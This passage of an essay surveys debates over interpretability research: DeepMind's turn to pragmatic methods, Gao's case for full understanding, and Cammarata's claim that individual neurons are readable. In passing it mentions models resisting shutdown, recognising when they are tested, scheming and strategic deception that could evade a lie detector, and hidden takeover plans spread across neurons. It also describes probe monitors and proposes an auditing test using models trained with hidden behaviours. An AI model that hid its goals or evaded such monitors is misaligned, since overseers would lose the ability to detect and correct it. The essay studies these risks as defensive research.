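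In September 2025 he went further, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field he had hoped for was probably dead.

### Why the team changed its aim

In December, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which they judge by measurable progress on tasks relevant to safety, regardless of method. They asked themselves whether they were just giving up, answered "Maybe?", and agreed that in a strictly technical sense they were. They still called reverse-engineering "one bet among several", said that it shouldn't stop, and could not rule out that it would work with more time.

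One of their reasons concerns the error that sparse autoencoders leave when they rebuild an activation. At least part of this error is meaningful, because when researchers train larger autoencoders, the new latents represent concepts that were previously in the error. The error is therefore not just interference between overlapping concepts, as a defender could argue. Nobody has found a size beyond which larger autoencoders stop finding new concepts in the error.

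Another reason is self-repair, the tendency of a network to compensate when one of its parts is removed. The standard way to find out what a part does is to remove it and measure the damage. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, while part B adds nothing as long as A works but adds 2 when A is gone. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, so A looks much less important than it is, and B looks irrelevant because removing it changes nothing. A researcher has to remove both to see the full loss of 3, and a network with a thousand parts has 499,500 pairs to try and many more groups of three.

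The models have also changed. Many interpretability methods trace how a model produces the next token from a single prompt. A model that reasons at length and uses tools samples thousands of tokens, each partly at random, and takes each one as input for the next step. Methods that follow gradients through the network can't follow them through this random sampling, and explaining one step completely does little to explain why the whole run went as it did.

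These reasons reach much further than the March announcement. A better autoencoder might reduce the error, but self-repair and long runs would cause trouble even with a perfect one. The team's doubts therefore extended beyond a single tool to whether models could be understood completely. But the same statement lists identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems as a possible research target, and includes whether models have goals, beliefs and intent among the questions worth exploring.

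The team also said there were stronger arguments for the change than its disappointment. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested, so there was more to study directly. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly valued results in the next two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. Someone confident that such AI is decades away has less reason to make the same change.

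### What the team did afterwards

The team's scope now includes any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour. Previously, the team wanted work to do both. The table sorts some of the research described so far by these two criteria.

| | To understand the model | For some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Finding latents for familiar and unfamiliar names | A linear probe that flags harmful requests |
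| Uses only text | Reading chains of thought to explain resistance to shutdown | Ordinary training and testing |

The probe that beat DeepMind's autoencoders is a good result under the new definition of mechanistic interpretability, though it would not have counted as mechanistic interpretability under the old one because nobody needed to understand what it had learned.

Monitoring with probes became one of the team's main practical contributions. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google has since put into versions of Gemini used by the public. Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little computation. In the 2025 experiment, a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B needed 3,584 multiplications for each activation it scored. The model itself needs roughly nine billion per token, one for each parameter, or about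 2.5 million times as many. A company can therefore run such a probe on every conversation, whereas having a second language model read everything could nearly double the computing bill.

Other projects still aimed to understand models, but only partially. In one, researchers supervised by the team compared a reasoning model with the base model it had been trained from, without needing a complete account of either. The two differed most at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers then let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that much of what training added was the ability to use the base model's existing skills at the right time.

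Another supervised project addressed the problem Sam Marks had cared about most, which was training data in which an unwanted cue is always present. During finetuning, the researchers removed the directions for undesired concepts from the model's activations so that it couldn't learn to rely on them. This reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts behaving badly in general. The pragmatic programme therefore still included the use of interpretability that Marks thought most promising.

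The team also looked for odd behaviour by reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, which required no access to activations. It found some awareness of being tested and signs of what it called frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

Gemma Scope 2, the set of autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, fits the new strategy less obviously. It was announced on December 22, about three weeks after the team changed direction, so the company had evidently kept putting real effort into such tools. But the team had objected to how much the field was investing in them and had never called them useless. With a public set, outside researchers don't have to train their own, and the team explicitly welcomes this kind of infrastructure. It also remained excited about autoencoder research that looks for evidence that a model is scheming.

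### The case for aiming at full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's statement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao published a reply of sorts, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared partial methods with debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be badly misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer watch the program run and notice several false assumptions at once. Gao expected full understanding to help in the same way when outward behaviour can't show which of two explanations is right, for instance whether or not a model is scheming.

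He also argues that future systems will probably look very different from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of seeing the failure coming. This challenges DeepMind's reliance on tasks to judge methods, because a method can score well on today's models and still fail on future ones, which matter more. The team concedes the risk, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

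Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. One measure he favours involves replacing a unit's real activations with those someone would predict from its written explanation, then checking whether the model still works. If the explanation leaves out something the model needs, performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so the field has to use weaker ones for now, but it isn't close to running out of measures.

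His evidence of progress was work on sparse circuits. A circuit is the set of parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. In 2022 researchers worked out a circuit for the simple task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most of the connection weights are zero, and explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

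Gao's group also used a stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers usually test this by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values and checking that the behaviour survives. If they average over prompts for the same task, the averages still contain whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Gao's group averaged over general training text instead, which removes most of this shared information.

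This is impressive, but the models were built to be readable. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison with 2022 harder, and that neurons picked at random from his models are much less clear than those in the circuits he isolated. He suggests an interpretable version of GPT-1, a small model from 2018, as a near-term goal. He hopes that the patterns researchers find in small models will help them with larger ones, and guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. DeepMind's team had already seen progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that they would become efficient enough to be useful at the frontier.

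A commenter on the essay asked what full understanding could mean, since no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Given time, a person might be able to answer any particular question about the model, but to be certain of the answer they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change it, which again takes all the detail. The commenter wondered how the ambitious approach would still differ from pragmatic interpretability if it aimed only for more robust answers than other methods provide. They disputed the goal more than the projects, most of which they liked and wanted to continue.

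### Do tasks crowd out understanding?

Judging research by tasks could also change which research continues. A project that uses a model's internals usually takes more resources than one that doesn't, but under its rule DeepMind compares both with the same simple baselines. Work that explains something about a model but improves no score may lose its funding, even if the explanation would have been useful years later. A commenter on the December statement argued similarly from history that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's theories would be useful, especially before those theories existed.

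The team answers that a task can test understanding, as when researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. This is a modest demand that scientists in any field would make, but a correct explanation may still be too incomplete to predict anything. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of this research to do. They argue only that researchers already do plenty because they enjoy it.

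The statement itself contains some of the best evidence for the objection. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which produced the steering result DeepMind admires most, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. One of its projects started from the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then looked for practical uses. DeepMind's team thinks the project might have failed if the researchers had needed to choose a task first. It attributes the success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers could repeat it. That may be true, but it makes the team's recommended two-week limit on open-ended exploration seem like advice for average projects, which rarely produce breakthroughs.

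### Neurons that may have been readable all along

On October 15, 2026, Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on its website. Cammarata questioned the original reason for building sparse autoencoders. He argued that most individual neurons have an understandable function, and that researchers, himself included, had misread the contrary evidence, which he had helped produce.

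The neurons are the units inside each layer's MLP. In many current models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and changes the residual stream by

h → h + a·w

Here x is the input to the MLP, g and u are two sets of learned weights, and w is a fixed direction belonging to that neuron. SiLU acts as a gate that lets large positive values through and keeps negative ones close to zero. When the gate is open, a can be positive, which adds w, or negative, which subtracts it. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate units and calls them poles.

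A latent in a sparse autoencoder also contributes a strength times a fixed direction. But neurons are part of the model itself, so their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, with no reconstruction error. If neurons were readable, one of DeepMind's main reasons for pessimism would no longer apply to the MLP layers, though the attention layers would still need their own explanation.

The best-known counterexample was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and decided it detects a V shape. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's original job expands to neighbouring cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, he estimates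 that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

News reports compared these figures with one from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then predicted the neuron's activations from it, and a neuron counted only if the predictions were good. Having one main job is an easier standard, which a neuron that fires mostly on mentions of Colorado meets even if "Colorado" is a poor guide to how strongly it will fire on a given word. Counting each pole separately also raises the total, since a neuron with one job at each end counts as two clean units instead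 of one mixed one.

A later check rules out one of these differences, the model's age, as the explanation for the jump. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Better tools and the easier standard might both have contributed to the jump, but nobody can say how much each did until somebody applies one standard to both sets of explanations. Cammarata warns that the result depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one examines and on what counts as a single meaning. He added an overall figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

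### How other researchers responded

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked mixed to him.

An OpenAI employee was more enthusiastic, comparing the essay to a major moment in scientific history, while Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models, according to a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review in *Media Monitor* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Cammarata's is about how many parts have a recognisable job and Hilton's is about how much of the computation anyone can explain. Knowing what each part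 does doesn't explain how the parts work together to produce an answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it. Praise from OpenAI's staff is therefore not quite independent evidence, although Gao, who also works there, was reportedly among those who found the essay merely fine.

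The technical evidence came in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that a Qwen model had selected for a token, and set the others to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9% on average, but this figure doesn't show how the increase was spread across tokens. If it were all on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9 times the model's average loss, which could wipe out some rare ability.

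The sparsity result also came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise each time. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family are sparser, with the share of neurons needed per token falling from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rises about twentyfold, so anyone trying to explain a larger model's prediction has far more of them to examine.

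Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme gives better support to Cammarata's view of what neurons mean. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, though someone who saw only the inputs would think it mixed unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

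A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tried neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. DeepMind got much the same result with autoencoders in 2025. This suggests that linear probes beat autoencoders more because the probes had labels than because autoencoders were flawed. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, which is closer to what safety researchers want from interpretability.

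### What could hide in the rest

Nanda's deeper worry was about combinations of neurons. As a deliberately silly example, he told reporters that a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. If 320 neurons in a layer matter for a token, they form 51,040 pairs, and researchers could label every neuron correctly without knowing what any pair does. Cammarata expects the opposite. He thinks each explanation narrows down the ones around it, as in a crossword, so the whole network may be easier to understand than a selected part. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what researchers need.

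Even a small unexplained share could matter. If 3% of units are unexplained, and a behaviour depends on 50 units picked at random, the chance that researchers understand all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. They may not need all 50, since someone who can read 48 of a plan's 50 parts will probably recognise it. DeepMind is betting that the important causes of behaviour are prominent enough to find, and that the rest mostly affects details. The bet is reasonable for common behaviour, but much less safe for rare behaviour or for a model under pressure to hide what it does.

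To get around this problem, one reader of Nanda's May essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything that might be hidden there. Nanda thought this could plausibly help but doubted that anyone could do it. He also objected that the exact strength of a unit's activation can carry information that its label doesn't mention. Gao's measure addresses much of this objection by feeding the model only the activations that the explanations predict.

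The same measure could be used for a fairly direct test of the disagreement. Organisers could train several models to have hidden behaviours, including some learned from rewards that no document describes. Investigators who didn't know the behaviours would explain as many neurons as they could, then submit their explanations. The organisers would run each model again with the unexplained neurons fixed at their average values, and once more with the explained neurons' activations replaced by the investigators' predictions.

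If a hidden behaviour disappeared in the first of these runs while the model's other abilities survived, it depended on the part nobody had understood, which would strongly support those who insist on near-complete understanding. If it disappeared only in the second, the labels left out something about neurons the investigators thought they understood, much as Nanda fears. If it survived both, the explanations contained enough to produce it, and the organisers could test how few of them an investigator needs to notice the behaviour. Needing only a few would favour DeepMind's approach. At present, the predicted activations would probably damage the model too much for the second run to be informative, so the first step is to measure how much of even a small model's ability remains when its activations are predicted from the explanations alone.
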